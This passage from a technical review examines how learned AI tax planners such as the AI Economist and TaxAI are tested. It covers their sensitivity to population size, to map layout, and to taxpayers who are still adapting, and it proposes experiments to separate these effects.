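Much of this effect would probably remain in a market with many traders, because a tax rate applies to everyone in the bracket at once. In an economy of 4,000 people with 1,000 such builders, no single builder could move the price, but all 1,000 would cut back together. The price would fall much as before, and people who sell wood would still lose income. Economists find the same kind of effect in large markets, where a tax on the buyers of a product also lowers the income of its sellers.

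The size of the spillover is less certain. With four taxpayers, one bracket's rate controls most of the demand for materials, but in a larger economy, builders' incomes would spread over several brackets. If a third of all purchases came from people in the 204-to-510 bracket and they bought 10 percent less, total demand would fall by about 3 percent before any change in price. Builders in other brackets would then buy some of the cheaper materials, which would reduce the drop. A planner trained on four people could therefore exaggerate how much a cut in that rate helps the poor.

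The Saez tax offers an indirect measurement. It performed best with an elasticity of 3, while the measured elasticity was 0.87. If this gap depends on the market being thin, it should narrow as the population grows. Zheng and colleagues searched for the best value separately in each scenario but report it only for the four-taxpayer economy. Publishing the value for the ten-taxpayer economy would give a first indication of whether the gap narrows, without new simulations.

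### TaxAI: from ten households to 10,000

The most extensive results for different population sizes come from *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which simulates a different economy based on the Bewley–Aiyagari model. Households in this model save because they cannot insure themselves against bad years, and each chooses how much to work and save. A single firm represents all businesses, and total labor and capital determine wages and interest. Starting wealth comes from 2022 survey data on American households.

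TaxAI avoids some of the small-population effects in Gather-Trade-Build. Households receive no equal rebate, so nobody gets back a share of their own tax. The government sets a smooth tax curve with a few continuous parameters, so there are no bracket edges to fit around individuals. In a small population, one household's work still affects wages. If an average household among ten doubles its work, total labor rises by 10 percent and the wage falls by about 3 percent. Among 10,000 households, the wage falls by about 0.003 percent.

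Mi and colleagues ran nine methods for setting the behavior of the government and the households, with populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 households. The government's goal was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output. The table gives GDP per household, in millions, for five of the methods. A dash means the method produced no result with that many households.

| Method | 10 households | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
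|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 170 | 15 | – | – |
| HATRPO | 32 | 17 | 20 | – |
| Independent PPO | 5.0 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| MADDPG | 3.2 | 11 | 17 | 17 |

The genetic algorithm recombines the best-scoring tax policies over many rounds, and its households follow a formula instead of learning. The other three methods with taxes use reinforcement learning, and independent PPO is the closest to the AI Economist's method. With ten households, the genetic algorithm scores more than five times as high as the best learned method. With 100, it trails HATRPO and independent PPO, so the ranking at ten households does not hold in the larger economy.

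Independent PPO's results barely change between 100 and 10,000 households, and MADDPG's barely change above 1,000. For these methods, ten households are too few and a thousand seem to be enough. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a refinement test on population size, but it tests output, not a learned planner's lead over the Saez tax, which Mi and colleagues didn't include.

The results also mix the effect of population size with two other changes. Mi and colleagues trained both the government and the households anew at each size, so a lower score can mean that a method learned less well. Larger populations are also more likely to include very high earners. In any step, a household has a chance of about 2 in a million of becoming a "super-star" whose work is worth 504 times the average. Over a full run of 300 steps, the expected number of such households is about 0.007 in a population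 of 10 and about 7 in a population of 10,000. The small economies therefore have almost none of the richest earners, who matter most for the best top tax rate.

### Replacing individuals with a distribution

Training becomes harder as the population grows, partly because a planner that tracks every household needs more inputs for each one added. Mean-field methods replace individual households with a distribution that shows what share of the population is in each situation and what those households do. A typical household responds to this distribution, which results from all households behaving that way. In the limit of an infinite population, no single household can move a price or its own rebate, and the planner can't single anyone out.

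*Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to TaxAI. The government announces its policy first, and the households respond. The planner's value function averages one term per household, each involving only the government and that household, so its inputs don't grow with the population. The paper compares this planner with other tax policies at 100 and 1,000 households.

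| Tax policy | GDP per household, 100 households | GDP per household, 1,000 households | Years the economy lasted, 100 households | Years the economy lasted, 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field planner | 9.6 trillion | 11.0 trillion | 300 | 300 |
| Saez tax | 2.3 trillion | 0.64 trillion | 300 | 101 |
| US federal tax | 0.49 trillion | 141,000 | 290 | 1 |

The planner's lead over the Saez tax grew from a factor of 4 to a factor of 17, whereas in Gather-Trade-Build it shrank. Most of the change comes from the baselines. The simulation stops early if inequality passes a threshold, if output can't cover spending or if a household goes bankrupt. With 1,000 households, the simulation under the federal schedule ended after one year. The GDP figures therefore depend heavily on how long the simulated economy survives, and they are weak evidence of how much a better tax policy could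 raise output in an economy that isn't about to collapse.

Mi and colleagues also used a Saez elasticity of about 1, which they estimated by regression. They did not search for the best value at each population size, as Zheng and colleagues did, so the growing lead may partly reflect a badly tuned baseline. Rawat reports the fourfold gain over the Saez tax alongside the claim that the method scales to 1,000 households, but the figure comes from the runs with 100.

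Mi and colleagues also ran the AI Economist's method in TaxAI. With 100 households, the economy lasted one year, or almost 300 years when the households started from behavior copied from real data. They report no result for 1,000 households. Because the outcome depends so much on the households' initial behavior, the comparison doesn't show what the AI Economist's planner would achieve in a large version of its own economy.

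Rawat describes a 2026 proof for mean-field methods that gives some guidance on how large a population must be. In a population of N, the most anyone could gain by deviating from the behavior learned for an infinite population shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. This worst-case bound is ten times smaller with 10,000 households than with 100. The rebate effect shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

An infinite population removes the artifacts that come from having few agents, but a fixed horizon can still cause others. Rawat also describes a 2026 mean-field method that models an infinite population. Its households remember past prices and live through an episode of fixed length. They spend their wealth just before the episode ends, which pushes interest rates up and wages down.

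### Recent models with many agents

Newer simulators routinely handle large populations. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports up to 10,000 agents and more than 25 economic problems, including tax design. Its survey of earlier simulators lists 10 agents for the AI Economist, 100 for EconoJax, a faster tax simulator, and 1,000 for a model of competing firms.

EconGym also lets researchers choose whether firms operate under perfect competition, oligopoly or monopoly. In Gather-Trade-Build, by contrast, market power results from the number of agents. Setting it directly lets researchers study a large population with a few powerful buyers, or a small one whose members all take prices as given.

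In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) tested how many learning households it takes to reproduce known economic models. One household, trained to save and consume in a standard model of business cycles, was enough to recover the textbook solution. They then used 20 identical households to approximate the Krusell–Smith model, which treats the population as a distribution. The relation between total capital in one period and the next was almost perfectly linear, as in the original.

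The match for inequality was weaker. The 20 households had a Gini index of 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the original model. Small samples understate the Gini index, but the usual correction, N/(N − 1), raises 0.18 only to 0.19, so something else accounts for most of the gap. A population can therefore be large enough to reproduce total output and savings but not the distribution of wealth, which matters for any planner rewarded for equality.

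Gabriele and colleagues also increased the number of households from 9 to 529, using an increasingly fine grid of productivity levels. This suits a refinement test because the added households fill in the same kind of population. However, they report rewards and computing time, and their economy has no tax planner. The ranking of algorithms again depended on size. PPO did poorly with few households and DDPG did poorly with many, so researchers who use one algorithm throughout could mistake its weaknesses for an effect of population size.

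Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, instead train simulated households to imitate survey data. The simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlap by 94.9 percent. A language model that tested tax policies in this simulation before choosing one achieved about 10 percent higher simulated GDP during an epidemic than the same kind of model choosing without testing. Households that imitate data are unlikely to exploit a rebate or a thin market, but they may also react too little to a tax that nobody in the data faced.

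None of these studies appears to have measured a learned planner's lead over a well-tuned baseline while changing only the number of taxpayers. The map also changed in Gather-Trade-Build, and the number of very high earners also changed in TaxAI. The models of Gabriele and colleagues keep more conditions fixed but have no planner.

### Copying the economy instead of enlarging it

A standard way to enlarge an economy without changing its character is to copy it. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf did this in 1963 to study how bargaining outcomes approach those of a competitive market as an economy grows. Researchers could do the same with Gather-Trade-Build by running 25 copies of the four-taxpayer map side by side, for 100 taxpayers in all, and connecting the copies through one market, one tax schedule and one rebate pool. Each taxpayer would walk the same distances and see the same amount of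 land as before.

In the copied economy, each person would get back only 1 percent of their own tax, and 25 copies of the best builder would compete for materials. The planner could still fit its schedule to the four skill levels, which would stay the same. If its lead over the Saez tax were smaller with 100 taxpayers than with 4, the most likely cause would be the thin market in the four-person economy, since the planner can cancel the rebate effect by adjusting its rates. Drawing new skills in every episode would then show how much of the remaining lead depends on the four fixed skill levels.

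Training with more taxpayers seems computationally manageable. With a shared neural network, 100 taxpayers supply 25 times as much experience per step as four, so training might need fewer steps. Gabriele and colleagues trained 529 households in about two hours on one ordinary processor, although their economy has neither a map nor a market for materials.

The original planner can't run directly in the larger economy, because its network takes as input the holdings of exactly four people. Its seven average tax rates can be reused if they are first converted for the rebate effect and the taxpayers are retrained under them. A rate of 60 percent with four taxpayers corresponds to about 45.5 percent with 100, since both take 45 percent of an extra coin once the rebate is counted. Without the conversion, the old schedule would take about a third more of each extra coin than it did in the original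 economy, and it could look worse for that reason alone.

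## One map at a time: Open-Quadrant and Split-World

In Gather-Trade-Build, the map determines who can collect wood and stone and who has to buy them, so a tax schedule that scores well on one map could do badly on another. Zheng and colleagues trained a new planner for each map they tried and scored it on that same map.

### Two layouts

The later version of *The AI Economist* uses two layouts, Open-Quadrant and Split-World. Open-Quadrant has four regions in a two-by-two grid, separated by water, with passages connecting neighboring regions. One region contains wood and stone, one only wood, one only stone, and one nothing. Taxpayers can walk to any region unless a house or another taxpayer is in the way.

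Building skill determines where taxpayers start. The least skilled quarter start in the wood region, the next quarter in the stone region, the third quarter in the region with both, and the most skilled quarter in the empty region. With four taxpayers, the best builder starts alone with nothing to collect, and must walk to other regions for wood and stone or buy them. This layout encourages trade. It probably also strengthens the link between the tax on incomes from 204 to 510 coins and the earnings of people who sell wood, because a builder who started beside wood and stone would buy less.

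The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also has a single map with four quadrants, but there Zheng and colleagues assigned skills and starting places at random. If they redrew these for each episode, with one taxpayer per quadrant, the planner had to find rates that worked across 24 arrangements, and its 16 percent lead over the Saez tax would not depend on one particular match of skill and place.

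Impassable water divides Split-World into two halves. The top half contains wood and stone, and the bottom half contains only stone. The market covers the whole map, so people in the bottom half can buy wood but can't collect it. Zheng and colleagues ran four variants with ten taxpayers each, and named them after the skill ranks of the people who start in the top half. These are the three best builders in Split-World-1,2,3, the three weakest in Split-World-8,9,10, and two of middle rank in Split-World-5,6.

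### The same ten skills, different taxes

When Zheng and colleagues rewarded the planner for equality times productivity, its tax rates on high incomes depended on where the two best builders started. The rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins was lower than the rates on incomes up to 84 coins if the builders started in the top half of the map, and higher if they started in the bottom half. The ten skill levels and the welfare score were the same in both cases.

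Zheng and colleagues consider these economies too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, but the rules of the simulation suggest one for this case. In Split-World-1,2,3, only the three best builders can reach wood, so they must gather all of it. In Split-World-8,9,10, the three weakest builders gather it and can sell it to the others. A builder who buys wood uses much less labor per house than one who gathers it.

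Suppose a house earns 25 coins, wood costs 6 and stone costs 4. A builder who buys both makes 15 coins for 2.2 units of labor. A builder who walks nine steps for the wood and buys only the stone makes 21 coins for 4.25 units. For someone who holds about 415 coins, one unit of labor lowers utility as much as four coins raise it. If we ignore the rebate, the builder who buys wood keeps building at tax rates up to 41 percent, and the one who gathers it only up to 19 percent, so a planner would have a sound reason to tax the best builders lightly when they collect their own wood. This explanation fits the direction of the result, but nobody has tested it.

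The planner's weakest result came in Split-World-5,6, where its lead over the US federal schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant. Its lead over the Saez tax was significant there, as were all its leads on the utilitarian score. Zheng and colleagues ran only five seeds for each Split-World variant, compared with ten for Open-Quadrant, so they could have missed a modest lead. Still, one would expect a planner trained for a billion steps to clearly beat untuned federal rates. One possible reason it didn't is that just two people collect wood for all ten, so the number of houses may depend mainly on how much those two gather. That would leave less for a better tax schedule to improve.

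### Adaptability or a fit to one map

Zheng and colleagues interpret the differences between schedules as adaptability. They point out that people of a given skill can reach different materials in different scenarios, and that equality and productivity vary between scenarios even without taxes. The wood example above supports their view.

However, the adaptation happens during training, and a finished planner may not adjust to a new map at all. The planner in the later version doesn't observe the map, because adding it made no difference in pilot experiments. That would be unsurprising if the pilots also trained on one fixed map, which looks much the same in every episode and so gives the planner little information. Gasztowtt and colleagues' planner did equally well with no useful observations, which also suggests that the planner fits its rates to the map during training and doesn't respond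 to it afterwards.

Each schedule may instead fit only one map and lose welfare on others. The published scores cannot rule this out because, according to the 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist*, each is an average over the last 3,000 episodes of training, all on the training map.

The distance between schedules doesn't settle the question either. The median distance of 0.57 between settings corresponds to a typical difference of about 22 points per bracket. In the earlier example where revenue is proportional to t(1 − t), a rate 22 points from the best one loses 19 percent of the revenue, which is more than the planner's 12 percent lead over the Saez tax. But the rate on a nearly empty bracket can change that much with almost no effect. The 0.57 also reflects differences in layout, welfare score and number of taxpayers. Only 300 of the roughly 2,900 pairs of runs used to calculate it compare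 two Split-World variants under the same score.

### Overfitting to fixed levels

A similar problem occurs in video games, where a reinforcement learning agent that practices on a few fixed levels can learn the right moves for those levels without learning the game. Its score on them keeps rising while its score on new levels stays low, which researchers call overfitting.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built the Procgen benchmark in 2020 to measure this. Each of its 16 simple games can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones from the same game. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues found that closing it could take as many as 10,000 training levels. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on generating machine-learning tasks automatically, cites Procgen as evidence that training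 on a broad distribution of levels helps agents generalize.

The problem persists with current methods. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 fixed levels in each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 new levels. In heist, 25 million steps of training raised the average score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agents did no better than random play after 8 million steps, and longer training did not help. In miner, the agents scored about five times as much as random play on new levels, so the severity of the problem depends on the game.

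The AI Economist's situation is closer to training on a single level. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in which a PPO agent's score rose steadily on the one environment it trained in but remained low on unseen ones.

A planner that sets a fixed tax schedule chooses only seven rates, so it has much less room to memorize a map than a game agent, which can memorize a long sequence of moves. But the planner trains on only one map, so nothing in training penalizes rates that would fail on another.

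In Gather-Trade-Build, the taxpayers and the planner can also both overfit. Taxpayers can learn where the wood grows, and the planner can learn which tax rates suit that map. If researchers moved both to a new map without further training, welfare could collapse only because the taxpayers no longer knew where to go. Testing the tax schedule requires retraining the taxpayers on the new map.

### Scoring every schedule on every map

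A table with one row for each learned schedule and one column for each map could show which interpretation is right. For each cell, researchers would fix the schedule, retrain the taxpayers on that map and record the welfare score. The diagonal cells, where each schedule is tested on the map it was learned on, correspond to the published results, and the other cells would be new.

Zheng and colleagues use ten taxpayers in five scenarios, Open-Quadrant and the four Split-World variants. These scenarios give 25 cells for each welfare score, or 125 training runs with five seeds per cell. The four-taxpayer scenario should stay out of the table because it also differs in number of taxpayers and grid size.

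Welfare levels vary between maps, so each cell should give the gain over the Saez tax on the same map. Both readings allow a schedule to do best on its own map, but they differ in how much it loses on other maps.

| How schedules do on other maps | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About as well as the schedule trained there | The differences between schedules hardly affect welfare |
| Worse than the schedule trained there, but better than the Saez tax | Part of the gain is general and part depends on the map |
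| Worse than the Saez tax | The gain depends on the map |

Keshari's results suggest two precautions. The first is to test a random tax schedule on every map as a baseline. If random rates score nearly as well as learned ones, a small loss on a new map is weak evidence about how well the schedule transfers. The second is to state exactly which policy is moved to the new map. In miner, the same trained network scored 5.93 on new levels when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities, but only 0.60 when it always took the most probable action. The tax planner also samples its rates, so a schedule made of its average rates is a different policy. Researchers should check that this schedule reproduces the planner's gain on the original map before testing it on another.

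### Tests since 2020

No such table appears to have been published for Gather-Trade-Build or its successors. Training time may be one reason. In *EconoJax*, Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2024) reran the original four-taxpayer training on a machine with 32 processor threads and needed a week for 150 million steps. At that speed, a run of a billion steps would take about 47 days, and 125 such runs would take 16 years on one machine. Retraining taxpayers who already know the basic rules should need far fewer steps.

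EconoJax is a faster version of the AI Economist, in which 100 taxpayers and a planner train in about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Much of the speed comes from removing the map. Taxpayers do not move, and how much they gather depends on their skill with each material, so skill partly replaces the map in determining who can obtain what. Researchers therefore cannot use EconoJax to test whether tax schedules depend on a map, but they could use it to test whether the schedules depend on the population.

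Ponse and colleagues trained planners on three similar skill distributions, with five runs each, and published the average schedule. Its rates rise with income, unlike the AI Economist's, and stay steady throughout an episode. Some other runs produced rates that fall with income or form an M shape. Ponse and colleagues warn that all of these results depend heavily on how they set up the environment. They report no scores for a schedule trained on one population and used on another, although computing a table like the one above would take about a day at their speed.

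EconoJax has a different map from the AI Economist, but it also has 100 taxpayers instead of four and three Dutch-style tax brackets instead of seven US ones. Any of these changes could have altered the tax schedule, so EconoJax's rising rates don't establish that the AI Economist's unusual schedule came from its map.

Mi and colleagues write in their EconGym paper that the AI Economist's simplified scenario leads to poor transferability. They are comparing the simulation with the complexity of a real economy, not asking whether a schedule carries over between two simulated maps. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) extends fast training to standard macroeconomic models, which now take seconds instead of hours. Similar methods could make it practical to produce the table with a map, but somebody would first have to rewrite the map and its movement rules to run on a graphics processor.

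### Random maps and a common schedule

The most direct remedy is to train on many maps. A generator could place wood, stone and water at random at the start of each episode, so the planner would be rewarded only for rates that work across maps. The taxpayers would need longer training because they would have to learn to find materials anywhere. The planner should probably observe the map again, as it did in 2020, because the map would differ between episodes.

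Researchers could then follow the Procgen procedure by training on 200 generated maps and testing on 100 new ones, retraining the taxpayers on the new maps. If the planner beat the Saez tax by 12 percent on the training maps and 3 percent on the new ones, most of its lead on the training maps would come from fitting those particular maps.

Moving the wood cells within the top half of Split-World leaves the same people in control of the wood, so a good schedule should still work, and one that fails has overfitted to the original layout. Putting different people in the top half changes the economy itself, so the best rates can reasonably change too. Researchers should test the two kinds of variation separately.

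A smaller experiment would have the best builder in Open-Quadrant trade starting places with the taxpayer who starts beside wood and stone, while everything else stays the same. This may need little new programming, because an example configuration of the released code, reprinted by Analytics India Magazine, loads the map from a single file and has a setting that appears to fix the four skills and starting places.

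A last comparison would measure how much fitting a schedule to each map is worth. Let W(τ, m) be the welfare on map m once taxpayers have adapted to schedule τ, divided by the welfare of the Saez tax there. Researchers would search for the single schedule τ_all with the highest average W over all maps, then compare it with the schedules τ_m trained for each map:

value of fitting = average over maps of [W(τ_m, m) − W(τ_all, m)]

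A fair comparison would put the same restriction on the Saez tax, giving it one elasticity for all maps instead of one tuned for each. The tax would still recalculate its rates from the incomes on each map.

Suppose the separate schedules beat the Saez tax by 12 percent on average and the common schedule beat it by 10 percent. Fitting a schedule to each map would add only 2 percentage points, and the common schedule would be the better candidate for a policy insight. If the common schedule beat the Saez tax by only 1 percent, most of the gain would be available only to a government that already knew which map it was on. A planner trained on random maps could try to infer the map from incomes and prices, and its lead over the common schedule on new maps would directly measure the adaptability that Zheng and colleagues describe.

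## Planners that move before taxpayers have finished learning

If a planner changes tax rates while taxpayers are still learning how to respond, their incomplete learning can distort its score on its training map as well as on a new one.

The true score of a tax schedule τ is the welfare W(τ, π\*(τ)), where π\*(τ) is taxpayers' behavior once they have fully adapted to it. During training, the planner instead receives W(τ, π), where π is their current behavior. If taxpayers adapt slowly, training rewards the planner for rates that work only on people who have not yet reacted. Real governments also collect more from a tax increase before people adjust, so the delay itself is realistic. The artifact arises when training ends before taxpayers have finished adapting, because the final score then includes revenue that would soon disappear.

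### A rate that looks best and turns out worst

Suppose a builder earns 20 coins per house. The first house each year takes effort worth 1 coin to the builder, the second 3, the third 5 and so on, so n houses take effort worth n² coins. The builder keeps building as long as the after-tax payment covers the effort for the next house, which means ten houses without a tax. The planner's score is the tax revenue, which the government gives to people who can't build.

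| Tax rate | Revenue while the builder still builds 10 houses | Houses after adapting | Revenue after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 180 | 1 | 18 |

At first, the 90 percent rate collects the most. Once the builder has adapted, it collects the least.

A lag can also hide the revenue gain from a lower tax rate. Suppose the builder has adapted to a rate of 90 percent and the planner then tries 50 percent. The builder still builds one house out of habit, so revenue falls from 18 coins to 10, and the planner goes back to 90 percent. If it had waited for the builder to adapt, it would have collected 50 coins. In this example the lag favors high rates whether the planner starts from a low rate or a high one.

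### The best-response gap

The best-response gap measures how far a taxpayer is from having adapted. It is the most that taxpayer i could still gain by changing behavior while the policy and all other taxpayers stay fixed:

gapᵢ = max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; τ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; τ)

Here Uᵢ is the taxpayer's total utility over an episode, πᵢ is the taxpayer's current behavior, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's and πᵢ′ is any alternative. A builder who still builds ten houses has a gap of 100t² at tax rate t, which is 4 coins at 20 percent, 25 at 50 percent and 81 at 90 percent. Once the builder adapts, the gap is zero. When every taxpayer's gap is zero, nobody can gain by changing behavior alone, and the taxpayers are in a Nash equilibrium.

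The welfare score can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. Suppose that at every tax rate, builders have moved 80 percent of the way from ten houses to the number that is best for them. Measured revenue then peaks at a rate of 62.5 percent, where builders average 5 houses and pay 62.5 coins. Fully adapted builders would average 3.75 houses and pay about 47 coins, so the planner's score is a third too high. The gap is only 1.6 coins because a taxpayer near the best choice loses little by building one house too many, but the government collects the full tax on that house. A test for unfinished learning should therefore track both the gap and how the welfare score changes as taxpayers continue to adapt.

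### How the AI Economist holds the planner back

In the AI Economist, the taxpayers' network receives the current rates as input, so a well-trained network already has a response to each schedule it has practiced. Taxpayers therefore don't start from scratch whenever a rate changes. The likely problem is that their response is still poor for some range of rates.

Zheng and colleagues take several precautions against this. In the later version of *The AI Economist*, taxpayers first train without taxes, for 50 million steps according to the text and 25 million according to the table of settings. The cost of labor starts low in this phase and rises gradually. Many actions require labor and few earn coins, so an untrained taxpayer who faced the full cost could learn to do nothing.

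Taxes come next, with every marginal rate initially capped at 10 percent. The cap rises to 100 percent over 27 million steps in the later version, and by 54 million steps in the 2020 version. Without the cap, a planner still trying rates at random could take nearly everything taxpayers earn, and they would stop improving. A tax can therefore look worse than it is if taxpayers haven't finished learning, because those who have given up on work pay little tax.

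The planner's entropy bonus is strongest over the first 50 million steps with taxes, so the taxpayers practice under many nearly random schedules before the planner starts to favor any of them.

The planner also learns more slowly than the taxpayers. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update to its network, is 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for the taxpayers. In each training round, the taxpayers' network gets 40 updates and the planner's gets 4. Together, these settings let the taxpayers' network change up to about 30 times as much per round.

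With these precautions, a lag as crude as the builder's is unlikely at the end of a run. But taxes are strongly random for only about 5 percent of the billion steps. After that, taxpayers practice mostly under schedules close to the one the planner currently prefers, and their response to other schedules may get worse as the network changes. If the planner then tries an unusual rate, its reward may reflect taxpayers' outdated habits. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

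### The evidence for convergence

In the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues trained for 400 million steps after introducing taxes, which they found long enough for both the taxpayers and the planner to settle into stable policies. In their captions for the charts of training progress and final outcomes, they state that the baselines have converged but do not mention the planner.

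Stability also doesn't guarantee a zero gap. In Maass and Janzen's career simulations, the learned policies were stable across seeds but still far from the best plan. A network can stop changing because it has found the best response, or because small adjustments no longer help and training never explores larger ones.

The later version trained for a billion steps. Zheng and colleagues compared results after 250 million steps with results at the end. Between those points, the planner raised the tax rates in the first, third and fourth brackets. Incomes before tax did not shift significantly, and incomes after tax became more equal.

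These rates may discourage little work, in which case the planner was right to raise them. This is plausible for the first bracket, which works like a fixed fee. Or the taxpayers may not have found a better response, although they had 750 million steps to look for one. The first explanation seems more likely, but measuring how far the taxpayers were from their best response would be a much better way to decide.

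The comparison also shows that the schedule was still changing after 250 million steps, but not whether it had settled by the end. Testing that would require comparing, for example, 750 million steps with a billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest stopping training when the rewards of the taxpayers and the planner no longer improve, but this rule cannot distinguish a best response from learning that has stalled short of one. They do not report a best-response gap in either version.

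Unfinished learning would affect some tax systems more than others. Taxpayers face the same rates for almost the entire run under the US federal schedule, while the learned planner keeps changing its rates. The planner's taxpayers therefore have the hardest learning problem and are the most likely to lag. The Saez tax falls in between because its rates follow recent incomes. If a lag raised or lowered the measured results, it would therefore also affect the planner's lead over the baselines.

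### Tax years that are too short

*LLM Economist* directly tests whether taxpayers have enough time to adapt. Its workers adjust their hours during a run, using past results recorded in their prompts, and its planner can change each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year and measured welfare as a share of the best achievable. The third column below is calculated from the first two.

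| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years in the run | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Welfare rose with the length of the year up to 128 steps and then stopped rising. This fits Karten and colleagues' separate finding that workers need about 120 steps to settle after a tax change.

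The total number of steps also varied, from 310 to 6,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of year length. However, the planner had a similar number of turns in most of the runs, and it did as well with 23 turns as with 47, so the time workers have to adapt seems to matter more than the number of tax changes. Karten and colleagues give a single figure for each year length, with no measure of variation between runs.

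In this case, the lag lowered the planner's result. A planner that changes the schedule every 8 steps receives welfare figures from workers who are still adjusting to the last change, so it can't distinguish good schedules from bad ones. It may abandon good schedules too early, as the planner in the builder example abandoned the 50 percent rate. The final measurement could also account for part of the shortfall, because Karten and colleagues measure welfare over one tax year. If that year was also 8 steps long, workers would still have been adjusting when it ended.

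Doubling the year from 128 to 256 steps recovered none of the last 10 percentage points, so they have a different cause. Most tests used Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters. When Karten and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o, the result rose to 98.2 percent.

This refinement test for unfinished learning would be useful for the AI Economist too. The closest equivalent there would be to vary how many updates the taxpayers receive for each planner update, from the current 10 up to perhaps 100. Lengthening the tax year would not be the right test, because the taxpayers' networks learn over many episodes and not within a tax year. If the planner's welfare and tax rates settled as the ratio grew, the taxpayers were probably keeping up.

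### Resetting the taxpayers for every policy

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt and colleagues separate the two levels of learning more strictly. For each policy, they reset the taxpayers to the same saved networks, train them under that policy for a fixed number of episodes, and then measure the score in separate episodes. The reset prevents a policy's score from depending on which one came before it, which can happen in joint training because taxpayers carry over learned behavior from the previous policy.

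The experiments used three small tasks instead of Gather-Trade-Build. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and the planner sets a three-tier tax on picking. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and the planner sets payments for picking, for cleaning and for everything else. In Contextual Escape Room, two of five agents must stand at the correct lever so that the others can collect a reward at a door, and the planner pays agents for moving to particular places.

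For Harvest and Clean Up, Gasztowtt and colleagues prepare the saved networks in two stages. They first train the agents without any policy until their behavior settles, then fix the layers that process the map and train the remaining layers on 27 different policies in parallel. After each reset, the agents get 5 more episodes in Harvest and 20 in Clean Up. In the escape room, they start untrained and get 2,000 episodes according to the text, or 500 according to the table of settings.

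Gasztowtt and colleagues chose these numbers as the minimum that produced certain rational behaviors. In Harvest and Clean Up, the agents had to overharvest when there was no policy, and in the escape room, they had to open the door under the payments known to be best. These standards are reasonable, but each covers only one situation. Agents who overharvest without a tax may still respond slowly to a heavy one, and a planner could exploit that. Measuring the gap under several very different policies would be a stronger way to choose the number of episodes.

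Gasztowtt and colleagues used the same number of adaptation episodes for every method except MetaGrad, which calculates how a policy changes the agents' learning and therefore needs much more computation with more than one episode. MetaGrad failed on all three tasks, though they also describe serious difficulties in tuning it. In Clean Up, it often kept rewarding agents for doing nothing useful until they stopped moving, which left it almost no signal to learn from. Zheng and colleagues designed their rate cap to prevent a similar collapse.

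#### A simple rival for the planner

One of the rivals was an epsilon-greedy bandit, one of the simplest learning algorithms. It treats each complete policy as one option and keeps an average score for it. It usually picks the option with the best average so far, and otherwise picks one at random. It has no neural network and does not observe the economy. The table gives the average score over ten seeds, with the standard error, and the number of measurement steps needed to reach that score.

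| Task | AI Economist score | Bandit score | AI Economist steps | Bandit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 44.7 ± 0.7 | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 984,000 | 587,000 |
| Clean Up | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 38.2 ± 1.1 | 2,465,000 | 2,003,000 |
| Escape room | 23.5 ± 0.5 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 5,050 | 4,840 |

The bandit matched the AI Economist's method in Harvest and the escape room, and it needed fewer steps in Harvest. The AI Economist did clearly better in Clean Up, where the payment for "everything else" has to be close to zero. It could learn this quickly because it sets each payment separately, while the bandit had to learn it again for every combination of the other two payments.

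Gather-Trade-Build resembles Clean Up in this respect. Its planner also sets each of seven rates separately, and a bandit could try only a tiny share of the 1.8 billion possible schedules, so the result doesn't show that a bandit would match the planner's lead over the Saez tax. But it does show that a learned planner can lose its advantage over a much simpler search when every policy gets the same time to take effect. This fits Gasztowtt and colleagues' finding that the planner did not need its observations.

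This protocol is rare in larger simulations because it takes so much computation. In Clean Up, the AI Economist's method tested about 820 policies before it converged, with 20,000 steps of adaptation for each, or about 16 million steps in total. In Gather-Trade-Build, if taxpayers needed 10 million steps to adapt to each schedule, 820 schedules would take 8.2 billion steps, about eight times as long as Zheng and colleagues' longest run. Joint training takes much less computation, and researchers could save the reset protocol for the final schedule and a few rivals.

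### Taxpayers the planner has not met

A planner could also do badly because real taxpayers differ from the ones it trained with. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the four-taxpayer version of Gather-Trade-Build. Alexander Trott and Stephan Zheng worked on both this paper and the AI Economist.

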